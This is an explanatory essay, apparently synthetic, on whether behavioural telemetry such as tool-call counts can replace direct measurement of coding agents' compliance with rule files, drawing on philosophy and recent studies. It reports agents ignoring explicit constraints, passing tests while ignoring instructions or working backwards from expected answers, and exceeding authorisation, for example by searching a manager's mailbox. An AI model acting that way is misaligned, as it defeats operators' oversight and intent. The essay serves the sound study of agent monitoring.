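# Whether behavioural telemetry can stand in for direct measurement of rule compliance in AI agents

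## The question and the argument for using telemetry

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command shell, a file editor or a database query. The model reads a task, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it has an answer. People give agents written rules about which commands to use, what to leave alone and what to do before calling a job finished. The software around the model logs every tool call. Behavioural telemetry is the part of that log that an organisation routinely exports to monitor its agents. The question is when this telemetry, especially a simple count of tool calls, can show that an agent followed a rule without anyone checking compliance directly.

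### An agent, its rules and its log

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and change software. Such an agent consists of a model and a harness. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" to mean the ordinary software that lets the model run commands, search the web and read or change files.

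An operator can give an agent rules in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before any conversation, and a user can type them in a message. A project can also keep rules in a file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session. The AGENTS.md website describes the file as a README for agents and lists its use at more than 60,000 open-source projects. For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) looked for the two files in 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects and found at least one in 26.3%. Among projects with such instructions, the median length was 818 words, and 98.2% included at least one rule. The most common specific subject was checking the work before declaring it done, which about half of the projects covered.

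Take one coding agent that works on the software of an online shop. Its AGENTS.md contains five rules:

- Run the tests before every commit.
- Use pnpm, not npm.
- Read a file before editing it.
- Never put customer data in a commit message.
- Prefer the smallest change that fixes the cause.

A commit is a saved change in the project's history, with a short message attached. pnpm and npm are competing programs that install the outside packages a JavaScript project needs, and mixing them can leave a project in an inconsistent state. The pnpm rule is also the standard example in *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) of a process constraint, his term for a rule about commands and tools. Sharma distinguishes these from rules about how the code reads and how its parts may depend on one another.

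Now suppose that someone asks this agent to fix an order page that crashes for customers without a phone number. The log of the (invented) session has five lines:

| Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Read | `src/orders/format.ts` | text of the file |
| 10:02:24 | Bash | `pnpm test orders` | one test fails |
| 10:02:41 | Edit | `src/orders/format.ts`, one line replaced | file saved |
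| 10:02:58 | Bash | `pnpm test` | all 212 tests pass |
| 10:03:37 | Bash | `git commit -am "Handle orders without a phone number"` | commit created |

Each line records one tool call, which is a request by the agent to use a tool, and shows the tool's name, the arguments and the result. Bash is the shell. The agent reads the file where it suspects the fault is, then runs the tests for that part of the shop and sees the failure. It changes one line, runs the full set of tests, and commits.

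A session's trace is the full ordered record of its messages and tool calls. According to *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code and Codex both store traces by default. Each trace contains the user messages, the model's visible output, tool calls with their raw arguments, and tool results, all with times, as well as the model's reasoning in encrypted form. The paper's own traces come from 43 developers' daily work. A single request, from the user's input to the agent's final answer, took 10.8 tool calls on average, so the five-line session is short, but not abnormally so. One session in a hundred had more than 1,400 calls.

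Telemetry contains less information than the trace. Anthropic's monitoring reference for Claude Code lists what the program exports when a tool call finishes: the tool's name, a success flag, the duration, the time, and the size in bytes of the input and output, among other fields. The export omits the commands themselves unless an administrator enables them.

The tool-use distribution holds even less information. It is the share of calls that goes to each tool, without the order or arguments of the calls. For the session above it is 60% Bash, 20% Read and 20% Edit, and real distributions are similar. SyFI TraceLab, the same research group's public and growing collection of traces, now covers 743,819 tool calls from 8,058 sessions. The site counts 159,000 Claude Code calls to Bash, 64,000 to Read and 37,000 to Edit. Together these make up 85% of Claude Code's calls, and Bash alone makes up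 a little over half. Codex's tools have different names, but its calls are concentrated to almost exactly the same degree. Drift is a change in this distribution from a baseline, such as last month's distribution.

A rule applies only on certain occasions. The commit at 10:03:37 is an occasion for the rule on tests and the rule on customer data, while the edit at 10:02:41 is an occasion for the rule on reading first. An agent complies with a rule when its behaviour satisfies the rule on an occasion where it applies. It also honours the instruction if the instruction is why it behaved that way. To measure compliance directly, someone takes one rule, finds its occasions in the table and judges each from evidence that bears on that rule. Inferring how the agent is doing on its rules from the 60% for Bash relies on a proxy, a quantity that stands in for compliance because it supposedly varies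 with it.

### Why people want telemetry to do this work

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that a rule file has no built-in way to confirm whether the agent obeyed it, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed without extra tooling. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared rule files with the commits that agents then made in the same projects. Agents complied more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into some that agents followed consistently and others that they essentially never followed, so an author would want to know which rules fall into each group.

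Developers do notice the failures. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The most common kind, at 38.33%, was one in which the agent violated an explicit constraint from the developer. In one case, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow, which would break the shop's fifth rule. The share of such violations grew over time even as the overall rate of episodes fell. These counts include only failures that a developer noticed and objected to in writing.

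An agent can also pass every test without following its instructions. *AgentSpy* (2026) records which files, commands and network hosts an agent touches and compares repeated runs of the same task. Among runs that had passed every test, two human assessors found some in which the agent had ignored part or all of its skill files (instructions for particular kinds of work) and others in which it had worked backwards from the expected answer. This is good reason to look at behaviour as well as outcomes, but it leaves open how to do so.

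Reading traces by hand does not scale, so the usual substitute is a second model that reads and judges them. This works up to a point, but the second model also makes errors. Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which found 29,896 candidate episodes in its first pass, then rejected nearly half of them in a second pass that checked each claim against the quoted evidence. When it went on to label the remaining episodes, it matched the experts' agreed answers 82% of the time on average. The two experts had matched each other 78% of the time before discussing their answers. This is respectable work, but it requires running a large model over every session in three stages and having human experts check its output. A team that wants a daily measurement will look for a method that needs less compute and expert time.

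Aegis' *Tool Distribution Drift in 1,960 Tau-Bench Agent Trajectories*, a post from an open-source monitoring project, argues for using telemetry. Its detector takes the first four and the last four tool calls of a session and computes the entropy of the tool names in each group. The entropy is zero when all four calls go to one tool and highest when they go to four different ones. A large fall from the first group to the last counts as drift. The calculation uses only counting, logarithms and averages. Two runs on the same trace give identical results, so a team can compare this month's model with last month's without worrying that the judge has changed in between. The code is about 120 lines of standard Python. Aegis reports that a rerun takes thirty seconds on a laptop and that the original work took three hours.

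Privacy may matter more than price. The Aegis detector reads only tool names, so prompts, arguments and the model's reasoning can all stay on the machine where the agent runs. For an online shop whose traces contain customers' addresses, this may decide whether it monitors its agents. Researchers also leave out text to protect privacy. Zhu and colleagues removed users' messages and the tools' input and output text from their published traces, but could still release counts, sizes and times for hundreds of thousands of calls.

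Another advantage of telemetry is its coverage. An administrator can turn on Claude Code's telemetry for a whole organisation through one managed settings file, though cloud sessions need some separate configuration. It then collects figures from every session the settings reach, without sampling or selection. Someone who reads twenty traces a week would probably miss violations of a rule that an agent breaks once in five hundred commits.

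Telemetry also describes real work. The alternative is to test the agent beforehand on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and benchmarks differ from daily use in ways that matter for rule compliance. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, consists of isolated problems from public projects. *Trace2Eval* (2026) sampled 20,000 traces of live use from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 concerned code, and found a much wider mix of activities than in SWE-bench, which is mostly debugging. Zhu and colleagues add that some benchmark settings give the agent only a shell. Without separate Read and Edit tools, the agent's tool-use distribution in the test is a poor guide to the one it will have at the shop.

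### The argument in six premises

Aegis itself claims rather little. Its post states outright that drift is not a bug in itself, and that the detector shows neither why the tool mix narrowed nor whether the task failed as a result. A team that wants to go from the same figures to "the agent is keeping its rules" needs a longer argument. Spelled out, it has six premises:

1. Each rule settles what counts as compliance. Given everything that happened on an occasion, there is a fact about whether the agent kept the rule.
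2. Someone can measure compliance directly, at least on a sample of sessions, so that there is something to check a proxy against.
3. The record contains what decides compliance. Whatever makes the difference between keeping and breaking the rule leaves a mark in the data that the monitor receives.
4. The proxy moves when compliance moves, and only then.
5. That relation holds for new models and new tasks, and it survives when someone optimises the proxy.
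6. Whoever relies on the monitor knows its remaining errors, and those errors are small enough for the claim in question.

If all six hold for a rule, a team can infer compliance with that rule from its telemetry without checking it directly. The argument applies to each rule separately. It might hold for the pnpm rule and fail for the customer data rule, or the reverse, and an average over the five rules would hide this difference.

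Each premise has some support. The work of Voria and colleagues supports the first two. They took explicit instructions from 621 versions of rule files and turned most of the instructions whose effects are visible in a project's files into small programs that test a commit for compliance. The detail in the raw logs supports the third premise. For example, the full five-line table shows that the tests ran before the commit, and it includes the commit message.

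The first half of the fourth premise has some experimental support. Gloaguen and colleagues gave coding agents the same tasks with and without rule files. With the files, the agents explored more, tested more and cost over 20% more to run, and the study's traces showed that they followed the instructions well. Voria and colleagues note that, in the same analysis, agents used the tools named in a file far more often than tools it did not name. So written instructions do affect tool use. The words "and only then" add a separate requirement, that tool use stays the same when compliance does.

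The fifth premise is about sessions that nobody has checked yet. It needs stating because agents change quickly. The traces that Zhu and colleagues first released span roughly eight months and 23 models. A team that calibrated its monitor in the first month would have been applying it to mostly different models by the last. Developers can also optimise for a telemetry measure without meaning to game it. If the shop's developers notice that sessions with more Read calls tend to go better, they might reword the rule file until the Read share goes up. They would still have to check whether the agent now reads the right file before it edits.

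How demanding the sixth premise is depends on what the team uses the monitor for. A monitor that is wrong half the time may be good enough for choosing which twenty traces to read tomorrow. But if the team wants to tell a client that no customer's name has ever gone into a commit message, the monitor would have to be very nearly perfect, and the team would have to know that it was.

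## What it means for an agent to honour an instruction

Premise 1 holds that each rule settles what counts as compliance. The pnpm rule seems to do this, since the agent ran either pnpm or npm. But an operator who asks whether the agent follows the rule may be asking whether it complies with the rule or whether it honours it, and these questions need different evidence. Philosophers distinguished the two questions long before AGENTS.md files existed.

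### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined boys learning English at two schools in Denmark, one using an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin and the other a streamlined modern one. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys all end up sounding alike. Each grammar fits every boy's behaviour, because it describes that behaviour truly, but it guides only the boys who learned from it, because guiding requires the grammar to be a cause of the behaviour.

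It is hard to tell from an agent's log which rule the agent is following. Many JavaScript projects contain a lock file, in which the package manager records the exact versions it installed. If pnpm made the lock file, a month of pnpm commands fits both the rule "Use pnpm, not npm" and the rule "use whichever program made the lock file".

Quine also held that a rule guides someone only if that person knows it and can state it. Noam Chomsky and his followers thought that speakers could have rules implicitly in mind without being able to state them. Quine did not rule this out, but he wanted evidence. If only one of two equivalent rules guides a speaker, he argued, that must make some difference to what the speaker would do in observable circumstances. King reports in *Quine and Chomsky* that Chomsky is generally thought to have answered these criticisms, though King disagrees. Such evidence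 is easier to get for an AI agent than for a human speaker, because an experimenter can rerun the agent on the same task without the rule.

Joseph Raz drew a similar line for reasons in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975, second edition 1990). A person conforms to a reason by doing what it is a reason to do, and complies with it by doing so for that reason. A driver whose engine dies at a red light conforms to the traffic rule without complying with it. Raz's "complying" is therefore stronger than "compliance" as people use the word for agents:

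| | Behaviour matches the rule | The rule is why |
|---|---|---|
| Quine | fitting | guiding |
| Raz | conforming | complying |
| AI agents | compliance | honouring |

### Counting occasions

Suppose the shop's agent spends a session answering questions about the code and never commits anything. It has not broken the rule to run the tests before every commit, but it has not kept it in any useful sense either, because the rule never applied. The compliance rate has to leave such sessions out:

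compliance rate = occasions on which the agent satisfied the rule ÷ occasions on which the rule applied

Suppose an agent is told to run the tests before every commit, and it works through 200 sessions in a month. In 50 of them it makes one commit, and it runs the tests before 30 of those commits, so its compliance rate is 30/50, or 60%. In the other 150 it only answers questions from staff. A dashboard that shows the share of sessions without a violation would give 180/200, or 90%. If the staff ask three times as many questions the next month and nothing else changes, the dashboard rises to 480/500, or 96%, while the agent still skips the tests before two commits in five. If the rule applies once in a share *a* of sessions and the true compliance rate is *c*, the dashboard shows 1 − *a*(1 − *c*), which approaches 100% as *a* gets smaller, whatever the value of *c*. If the rule never applies,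 the compliance rate is 0/0 and should be recorded as "no occasions".

A circuit that never sends a request satisfies the requirement that every request gets a reply. Engineers who prove properties of chips and programs call this vacuous satisfaction. A checking tool that reports only "satisfied" doesn't show that the requirement was never tested, so careful engineers also check that a request can occur.

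Voria and colleagues calculated a compliance rate for each instruction using only commits that changed a relevant kind of file. A Python naming rule, for example, doesn't apply to a commit that changes only a configuration file, but a script that looks only for violations would count that commit as compliant. Of the 4,123 instructions for which they had a script, 2,070 never had an applicable commit. The other 2,053 had an average compliance rate of 59.8%. Counting the untested instructions as followed would have raised the average to about 80%. Many of the measured rates were also based on few commits. Half of the tested instructions had three or fewer applicable commits, and about a quarter had exactly one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. A compliance rate should therefore be reported with the number of applicable commits used to calculate it.

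Compliance with prohibitions is harder to assess, because it is less clear when they apply. Take the rule against customer data in commit messages, and suppose the agent makes 1,000 commits. It read customer records before 40 of them, and in 4 of those 40 it put a customer's name in the message. The agent complied in 99.6% of all commits, but in 90% of those where it had customer data to leak. The wording of the rule supports either count. The 90% is much more informative about the agent, because the 99.6% mostly counts commits where it had nothing to leak.

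### Coincidence, loopholes and conflict

An agent may also do what a rule requires when it would have done the same without the rule. If the harness blocks edits to any file that the agent has not yet read, the agent will comply perfectly with "Read a file before editing it", and would still do so if someone deleted the instruction. This coincidental compliance is real and belongs in the numerator, unlike vacuous compliance, but the agent is not honouring the instruction. Voria and colleagues acknowledge that they never saw what an agent would have produced without a given instruction, so some of the compliance they measured may reflect the habits of the model or of programmers generally. They think this risk is smaller for project-specific directives than for generic good practice, which seems right.

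An agent can also keep the letter of a rule and miss its purpose. Suppose it runs the test command on an empty folder before committing. The test program finds nothing to run and, depending on its settings, reports success. The agent did run a test command, and the log records it, but the owner wanted to learn whether the change broke the shop, and the agent still doesn't know. The rule as written also doesn't require the tests to pass, so an agent that sees twelve failures and commits anyway has arguably kept it.

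An instruction to run the tests before every commit has at least two readings, "run a test command" and "run the tests that could catch a mistake in this change". The same behaviour usually satisfies both, so ordinary sessions don't show which one the agent is following. The readings differ when the test folder is empty, because a test command can run without checking anything. Anyone measuring compliance has to choose a reading before counting, because the rate depends on it. Of 50 commits, 48 might follow some test command, 41 a run that covered the changed code, and 38 a run that covered it and passed. The same agent would then score 96%, 82% or 76% on the same rule. It is better to rewrite the rule as "Run the full test suite before every commit, and commit only if it passes."

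The last hard case is a conflict between rules. Suppose the tests for one old part of the shop work only under npm. An agent that has changed this part can test with npm and break the pnpm rule, or commit without testing and break the test rule. It can also stop and ask, which keeps both rules only because it avoids the commit. Judged one rule at a time, an agent that tests with npm has kept the test rule and broken the pnpm rule, but it would be odd to hold this against the agent when no commit could have satisfied both.

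When two rules conflict and the owner has ranked them, it makes sense to exclude that occasion from the lower rule's denominator and count it separately as a conflict. If the owner has not ranked them, the conflicts should still be reported separately. Suppose the pnpm rule applied 50 times and the agent used npm only in the 5 conflicts. The compliance rate is 90% with the conflicts included and 100% without them, and readers should be able to see both.

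Raz's theory is useful for conflicts between a rule and a passing demand. He held that a mandatory rule is both a reason to act and an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain competing considerations. Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, calls this notion "remarkably constant" over some fifty years of Raz's work. Suppose an owner tells an agent to "run the tests before every commit", and a user later types that the shop is down and the fix cannot wait for the tests. Whether the agent should commit at once depends on whether the owner meant the rule to exclude urgency as a consideration or only to weigh against it, and the wording of the rule does not settle this.

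Premise 1 is therefore false of most rules as people write them. It becomes true of a rule once someone has specified when the rule applies, which reading counts and how to resolve conflicts. This takes a minute for the pnpm rule but may be impossible for "Prefer the smallest change that fixes the cause", since two competent developers can disagree about which change was smallest and what the cause was.

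### Running the task without the rule

To find out whether an agent honours a rule, an experimenter runs the same tasks with and without the rule and compares the compliance rates. Suppose the agent complies on 90% of occasions when given the rule and 85% when not. Compliance is high, but the rule adds only five percentage points. In a hundred occasions, the rule made the difference on at least 5, which is the net gain, and on at most 15, because the agent would have complied on the other 85 anyway. If the number is above 5, the rule must also have led the agent not to comply on some occasions when it otherwise would have. A rule that the agent keeps 60% of the time when instructed and 2% of the time otherwise has lower compliance but a larger effect, at 58 points.

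The comparison gives an average and does not identify which commits were among the five. It can also miss cases in which the agent acted on the rule but would have done the same for another reason. Detecting small effects requires large samples. An experimenter needs about 680 independent occasions in each arm to have an 80% chance of telling 90% from 85% at the usual 5% significance level. Since the rule may change how often the agent commits, the experimenter should also report the number of occasions in each arm as part of the result.

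In the arm without the rule, the agent must also have no way to find it. Gloaguen and colleagues noticed that one of their agents, running GPT-5.1 mini, often issued several commands to find the rule file and then read it again, although the harness had already loaded it. An agent like that would find a copy left on disk. The experiment in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) guards against this by removing the project's own AGENTS.md in every condition, so the agent gets only the context that the experimenters inject. If a rule also appears in the README, deleting it from only one place may change little.

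The best available evidence on tool rules comes from Gloaguen and colleagues. Agents used uv, a program that manages Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the rule file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. For project-specific tools, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. Differences this large are hard to explain unless the files had some effect.

These figures are counts of tool use, not compliance rates. An agent could average 1.6 uses of uv by using it at every opportunity, or by using it once or twice and its older rival pip the rest of the time. The comparison is also between files that mention a tool and files that do not. A project whose file mentions uv is probably built around uv, so some of the gap may come from the project itself. The same study avo

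ids this problem by comparing identical tasks with and without the whole file, and the files still increased the use of project-specific tools. The files therefore do guide agents, but how much any one rule contributes remains unknown.

One of the study's smaller experiments came close to testing whether an agent acts because of an instruction. The researchers had a model delete a single category of content from automatically generated rule files, then reran the tasks with GPT-5.2. Without the testing instructions, the average cost of a task fell from $0.47 to $0.37 on their own benchmark and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench, while the success rate did not change significantly. Evidently the agent had been doing something because of those instructions. The same design would test whether an agent honours a rule if researchers deleted one rule at a time and measured compliance.

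Telemetry from ordinary work cannot replace this experiment, because every session at the shop runs with the rule file in place. However many sessions the team collects, it will have none without the file for comparison.

### Reciting a rule and keeping it

An easier test is to ask the agent what its rules are. This is close to Quine's condition that the person guided by a rule can state it, and an agent that recites all five of the shop's rules on request inspires some confidence. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested how much confidence it deserves, using chat dialogues rather than coding sessions. At the start the user gives a lasting rule, for instance that every answer must end with its exact word count in brackets. Some turns on related topics follow without repeating the rule. The experimenters then copy the dialogue into two branches. In one they ask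 the next ordinary question and check whether the answer follows the rule. In the other they ask the model to list its active instructions. Because the branches are separate, the recall question cannot remind the model of the rule before it answers the ordinary one.

For each pair of branches, *r* is 1 if the model recited the rule and *b* is 1 if it kept the rule, and each is 0 otherwise. The measure is the average of |*r* − *b*| over all pairs. This equals the share of pairs in which the model recited the rule but broke it (*r* = 1, *b* = 0) plus the share in which it kept the rule without reciting it (*r* = 0, *b* = 1). The measure compares *r* and *b* within each pair because the two kinds of disagreement can cancel out in overall rates. If a model recites and breaks the rule in 10 pairs out of 100, and keeps it without reciting it in 10 others, its overall recall and compliance rates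 are identical even though *r* and *b* differ in a fifth of the pairs.

The main result is that in 88.6% of failures (70 of 79) the model could still recite the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone accounted for 47 of the failures, although the share was still 84.4% without it. A more serious limitation is that an answer counted as a failure if it broke the rule or handled the user's immediate question badly, so some of the 79 may have followed the rule.

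A cleaner follow-up check left out Gemini, used fixed programs to score only the rule, and ran 216 pairs over six models, with dialogues of up to 50 turns. At 50 turns, the models recited numerical rules 100% of the time but followed them 79.2% of the time, failing in 5 of 24 pairs. The sample is small, but all five failures came where the model had to count something in its own answer. The models knew the rule but apparently could not follow it reliably while writing.

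An agent can also keep a rule without reciting it. In another small check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in six dialogues out of ten, keeping the rule in one branch but not reciting it in the other. In one of the six, it ended its answer with the required bracketed count but refused to state the instruction when asked. This doesn't refute Quine, because refusing to state a rule is different from being unable to. Whether an agent recites a rule therefore gives an operator poor evidence of whether it keeps the rule.

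Zhu and Yuan also looked at rules that the user later changed or withdrew. Given only the dialogue, the models wrongly followed the old rule in 1 of 35 cases. When Zhu and Yuan added an outdated reminder of the old rule, this rose to 26 of 35. The reminder clearly influenced the models, but it led them away from what the user now wanted. A withdrawn rule no longer applies, and a monitor that kept checking it would score these 26 answers as successes.

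### When honouring matters

An operator may object that it makes no practical difference why an agent complies. The shop's owner wants tested commits and no customer names in the commit messages, and does not mind whether the agent complies because it read AGENTS.md or out of habit. Raz would largely have agreed, since he thought that reasons generally require only that we conform to them, whatever our motive. The objection is correct for questions about what has already happened. If a client asks whether any customer's name went into a commit message last year, the compliance record is enough to answer, and an experiment without the rule would add nothing.

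The reason an agent complies matters when the operator is about to change something. Compliance that comes from a model's habits can disappear with the next model, even though the rule file stays the same. The owner might also switch the shop from pnpm to another package manager and edit the line in AGENTS.md. If the agent had been following the lock file all along, the new line may do nothing until someone replaces the lock file too. Whether a line is worth keeping also depends on its effect, because instructions cost money to follow. A rule that raises compliance from 85% to 90% may be worth the money for customer data but not for code style. When an agent often breaks a rule, comparing its behaviour with and without the rule helps the operator choose a fix. A rule with a large effect may only need clearer wording, while one with almost no effect probably needs a program that blocks the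 commit.

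## How compliance is measured directly

Premise 2 holds that someone can measure compliance directly, at least on a sample of sessions. The four main ways are to inspect the files or database the agent leaves behind, check the trace with a test written for one rule, ask a second model to judge, and ask a person to judge.

A test on the trace is direct measurement, even though it uses the tool log. For example, the shop's team could search a month of Bash calls for commands that install packages and check whether each one used pnpm or npm. This would show whether the agent followed that one rule each time it applied. A fall in Bash's share of all calls from 60% to 52% comes from the same log, but it doesn't show whether the agent followed any rule on any occasion.

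### Inspecting what the agent leaves behind

Some rules concern the result of the work, which can be inspected afterwards. If a shop's coding agent may not put customer names in commit messages, a script can compare each message in the Git history with the customer table and report any name that appears in both. If a support agent may not refund more than €100, the refunds table shows whether it did. These checks don't depend on which tools the agent used.

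Voria and colleagues tested how far this method can be applied to real rule files. Across 268 public projects, they linked 621 versions of rule files to 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex made while those versions were in force. They used a small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to extract 14,902 candidate instructions and label each by whether the file states it outright, whether it describes something concrete for the agent to do, and whether someone could check it from the changed files alone. One of the researchers then reviewed the model's labels for 84 of the rule files.

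| Instructions that remain | Model, all files | Human-checked sample |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14,902 | 2,114 |
| Stated outright | 10,324 (69.3%) | 1,403 (66.4%) |
| Also concrete | 8,726 (58.6%) | 1,145 (54.2%) |
| Also checkable from files | 6,552 (44.0%) | 585 (27.7%) |

The model's and the researcher's answers roughly agree in every row except the last. In that row, over 90% of the researcher's corrections changed a yes to a no, so the 44.0% is an upper bound. If the sample is representative, the true number of checkable instructions is closer to 4,000 than to 6,552.

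"Run the linter" is one of the instructions that drop out in the last row. A linter is a program that checks code for style faults and likely mistakes. If it finds nothing, the files stay the same. If it finds a fault and the agent fixes it, the files look as if the agent had written the code properly the first time. Clean files therefore don't show whether the agent ran the linter. This problem is most common among instructions about building and running the software. Of 767 that were explicit and concrete, the model judged only 189 to be checkable from files. Two of the shop's five rules have the same problem, since no file shows whether the agent ran the tests before committing or read a file before editing it.

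For each of the 6,552 instructions, another model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten test cases. Each test case paired an invented commit that followed the rule with one that broke it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it got at least two of the ten cases right and another script passed at least 60% of the same cases. They accepted scripts for 4,123 instructions (62.9%). The share was 75.6% for configuration rules and 48.5% for security rules.

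The threshold of two cases out of ten was low, and many faulty scripts met it. One of the researchers read 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly checked what the instruction asked for. The most common fault was treating an example as the rule. Suppose the shop's file said "Name each test file after its module, for example `orders.test.ts`". A script with this fault would require a file called `orders.test.ts` in every commit and fail an agent that had correctly written `payments.test.ts`.

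Other faults make the scripts too lenient. Of the accepted scripts, 62.3% return "compliant" for a commit that contains nothing relevant to the rule, which is the vacuous compliance described earlier. The filter by file type removes most such commits, but it still counts a change to any Python file as an occasion to apply a rule about one particular kind of Python file.

The scripts also receive whole files from before and after the commit, without a list of the changed lines. They may therefore mark an agent that fixes one line in an old file as non-compliant because of a badly named function that someone else wrote. Some of these errors raise the measured compliance rate and others lower it, and Voria and colleagues could not determine the net effect.

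Voria and colleagues found an average compliance rate of 59.8%, but agents followed most instructions either always or never. They followed 54.4% of the tested instructions in every applicable commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some. This split is partly due to the small number of applicable commits per instruction, but among instructions with at least five, 86.2% were still followed always or never. Voria and colleagues conclude that checking a handful of rules reveals little about compliance with the rest.

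That conclusion is sensible, but faulty scripts would produce the same pattern however many commits there were. A script that requires `orders.test.ts` fails almost every commit, and one that never detects a violation passes them all. About three in ten scripts were faulty, so some of the 37.3% probably reflects script errors rather than the agents' behaviour.

Instructions about implementation details had an average compliance rate of 63.6%, against 49.2% for instructions about testing. This was the only difference between categories that remained when Voria and colleagues required more commits per instruction. Instructions about the development process had the lowest rate among the larger categories, at 34.0%, but there were only 50 of them.

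Copilot's rate was 66.0%, Claude Code's 52.2% and Codex's 51.2%. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code also held under the stricter requirement. Differences in the rule files may still explain the gap, because the comparison did not adjust for which rules each agent's files contained.

Only 13.8% of the candidate instructions produced any measurement of compliance. A larger collection of commits would reduce some of the losses by including more occasions when the instructions apply, and a better model would reduce others by writing better scripts. But even better scripts could not detect from the files whether an agent had run a linter.

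### Testing the trace for one rule

The trace records the linter run as a Bash call with `pnpm lint` or something similar in its arguments. It also records the order of events, which the shop's test rule depends on. A check for that rule finds each `git commit` call and the last edit before it, then looks for a test run between the two. In the session on the order page, the last edit was at 10:02:41, the full test run at 10:02:58 and the commit at 10:03:37, so the agent followed the rule.

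Without the run at 10:02:58, a cruder script that looked for any test command before the commit would still have passed the session. It would have counted the run at 10:02:24, which came before the edit and so could not have tested it.

When such a test is wrong, it has usually missed an action that took an unexpected form. The agent might run the tests with `make check`, or the project might be set up so that git runs them at every commit. A script that searches for `pnpm test` would report a violation in both cases.

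*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) presents BS-Bench, a benchmark of rule-specific log tests. In its main task, the agent is told to check 50 files and to open each one individually, but it also has a tool that processes the files in a batch. The log shows which tool the agent used, so a short script can check whether it complied.

Other tasks need different tests. In one, the agent must scan for personal data, mask it and only then analyse the files, so the script checks the order of the calls. In another, the agent must record a reason for every decision, so the script matches decisions with reasons. According to Shin, when the log scores were reduced to a yes or no, they agreed with human reference labels at least 95% of the time.

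Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, each ran the file-reading task ten times under the default conditions, and none of the 60 sessions complied. When Shin removed the tools that let an agent delegate the reading, the compliance rate rose to 74.7%, although Llama 3.3 70B reached only 24%. The increase shows that compliance depends heavily on the available tools. It is weaker evidence that the models had started to follow the instruction, because removing the batch tool also removed the easiest way to break it.

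The 0 out of 60 is hard to interpret. Shin gives the wording of the default condition as "check these files", which does not specify how to read them. If the default sessions contained no other instruction, the rule never applied and the result should be reported as "no occasions" instead of 0%. But Shin also reports that Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its default sessions, which suggests that it had received one.

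Compliance depended on the wording. With the explicit prohibition "do NOT batch read", compliance was 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, 10% for Llama and still 0% for GPT-4o. Mentioning a deadline also raised Claude Sonnet 4's compliance from 0% to 100%, an unexpected effect of time pressure.

Compliance varied just as much between tasks. Averaged over the six models, it was 4% for masking personal data before analysis and 97% for recording reasons. Shin attributes this gap to training that rewards models for text people like, since people like to read reasons but never see the masking step. The results fit this explanation, but the tasks also differ in difficulty and in how many steps can go wrong.

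The study is a single-author preprint on models that are now old and that their providers can change without notice. It is more useful for showing that researchers can settle questions about procedure with logs than for estimating how often current agents comply.

Log tests can also check prohibitions if someone lists the forbidden calls in advance. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* for 648 simulated tasks and 25,207 sessions. Their script counts a call as a violation if it uses a listed tool and its arguments include the listed ones. They use "drift" to mean that an agent exceeds its authorisation, not that the distribution of its tool use changes. In one of their examples, the agent has to draft a follow-up email from a contact record, but it also searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

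This test misses every violation the designers did not anticipate. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore understate violations by highly capable models, which may find unauthorised routes that nobody listed. The script can also flag calls that are allowed. When one person audited 20 of the tasks, all the annotation errors were entries in the list of forbidden calls that left out a required argument. For example, if an entry specifies the mailbox tool but not whose mailbox is off limits, the script will also flag a search of the user's own mailbox.

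The same audit found a way to comply and still finish in only 14 of the 20 tasks. In the other six, the test may count violations that the agent could avoid only by not finishing.

### Turning a rule file into checks

Sharma's ContextCov turns a rule file into executable checks, which saves developers the time of writing a test for every rule by hand. It keeps the headings above each instruction, because "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" does not apply to the whole project. A model rewrites each instruction as a sentence that makes sense alone and sorts it by the kind of evidence needed to check it. A coding agent then writes the check, which developers can read and edit before anyone uses it.

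For rules about commands, ContextCov adds a substitute program called `npm` to the list of places where the shell looks for programs, so that the shell finds it before the real one. The substitute runs the checks and either blocks the command with an explanation or passes it on to the real npm. Programs that the agent starts usually inherit this list, so the substitute should also catch an npm command inside a setup script, where the agent's own log would show only the script's name.

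Checks that parse the code test the rules about readability, and checks that follow imports test the rules about how parts of the code may depend on each other. A model assesses compliance with rules that depend on intent, and its verdicts only produce warnings.

ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. It takes "Use pnpm" to forbid npm, yarn and bun everywhere in the project, although the rule's author may have meant only to forbid npm in one folder. Sharma argues that a false alarm prompts the developer to clarify the rule, while a missed violation goes unnoticed. Strict interpretation is reasonable for a tool that blocks commands, but the resulting compliance rate may understate how often the agent followed the rule as its author intended it.

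Sharma produced 788 checks for 12 well-known Python projects and ran them on the projects' existing code, where they flagged 5,435 possible violations. Human reviewers examined a random 384 of these and judged 82.81% to be real. This is better than the result for the scripts of Voria and colleagues, but the two results measure different things. Sharma's figure is the share of flagged violations that are real, and it doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed.

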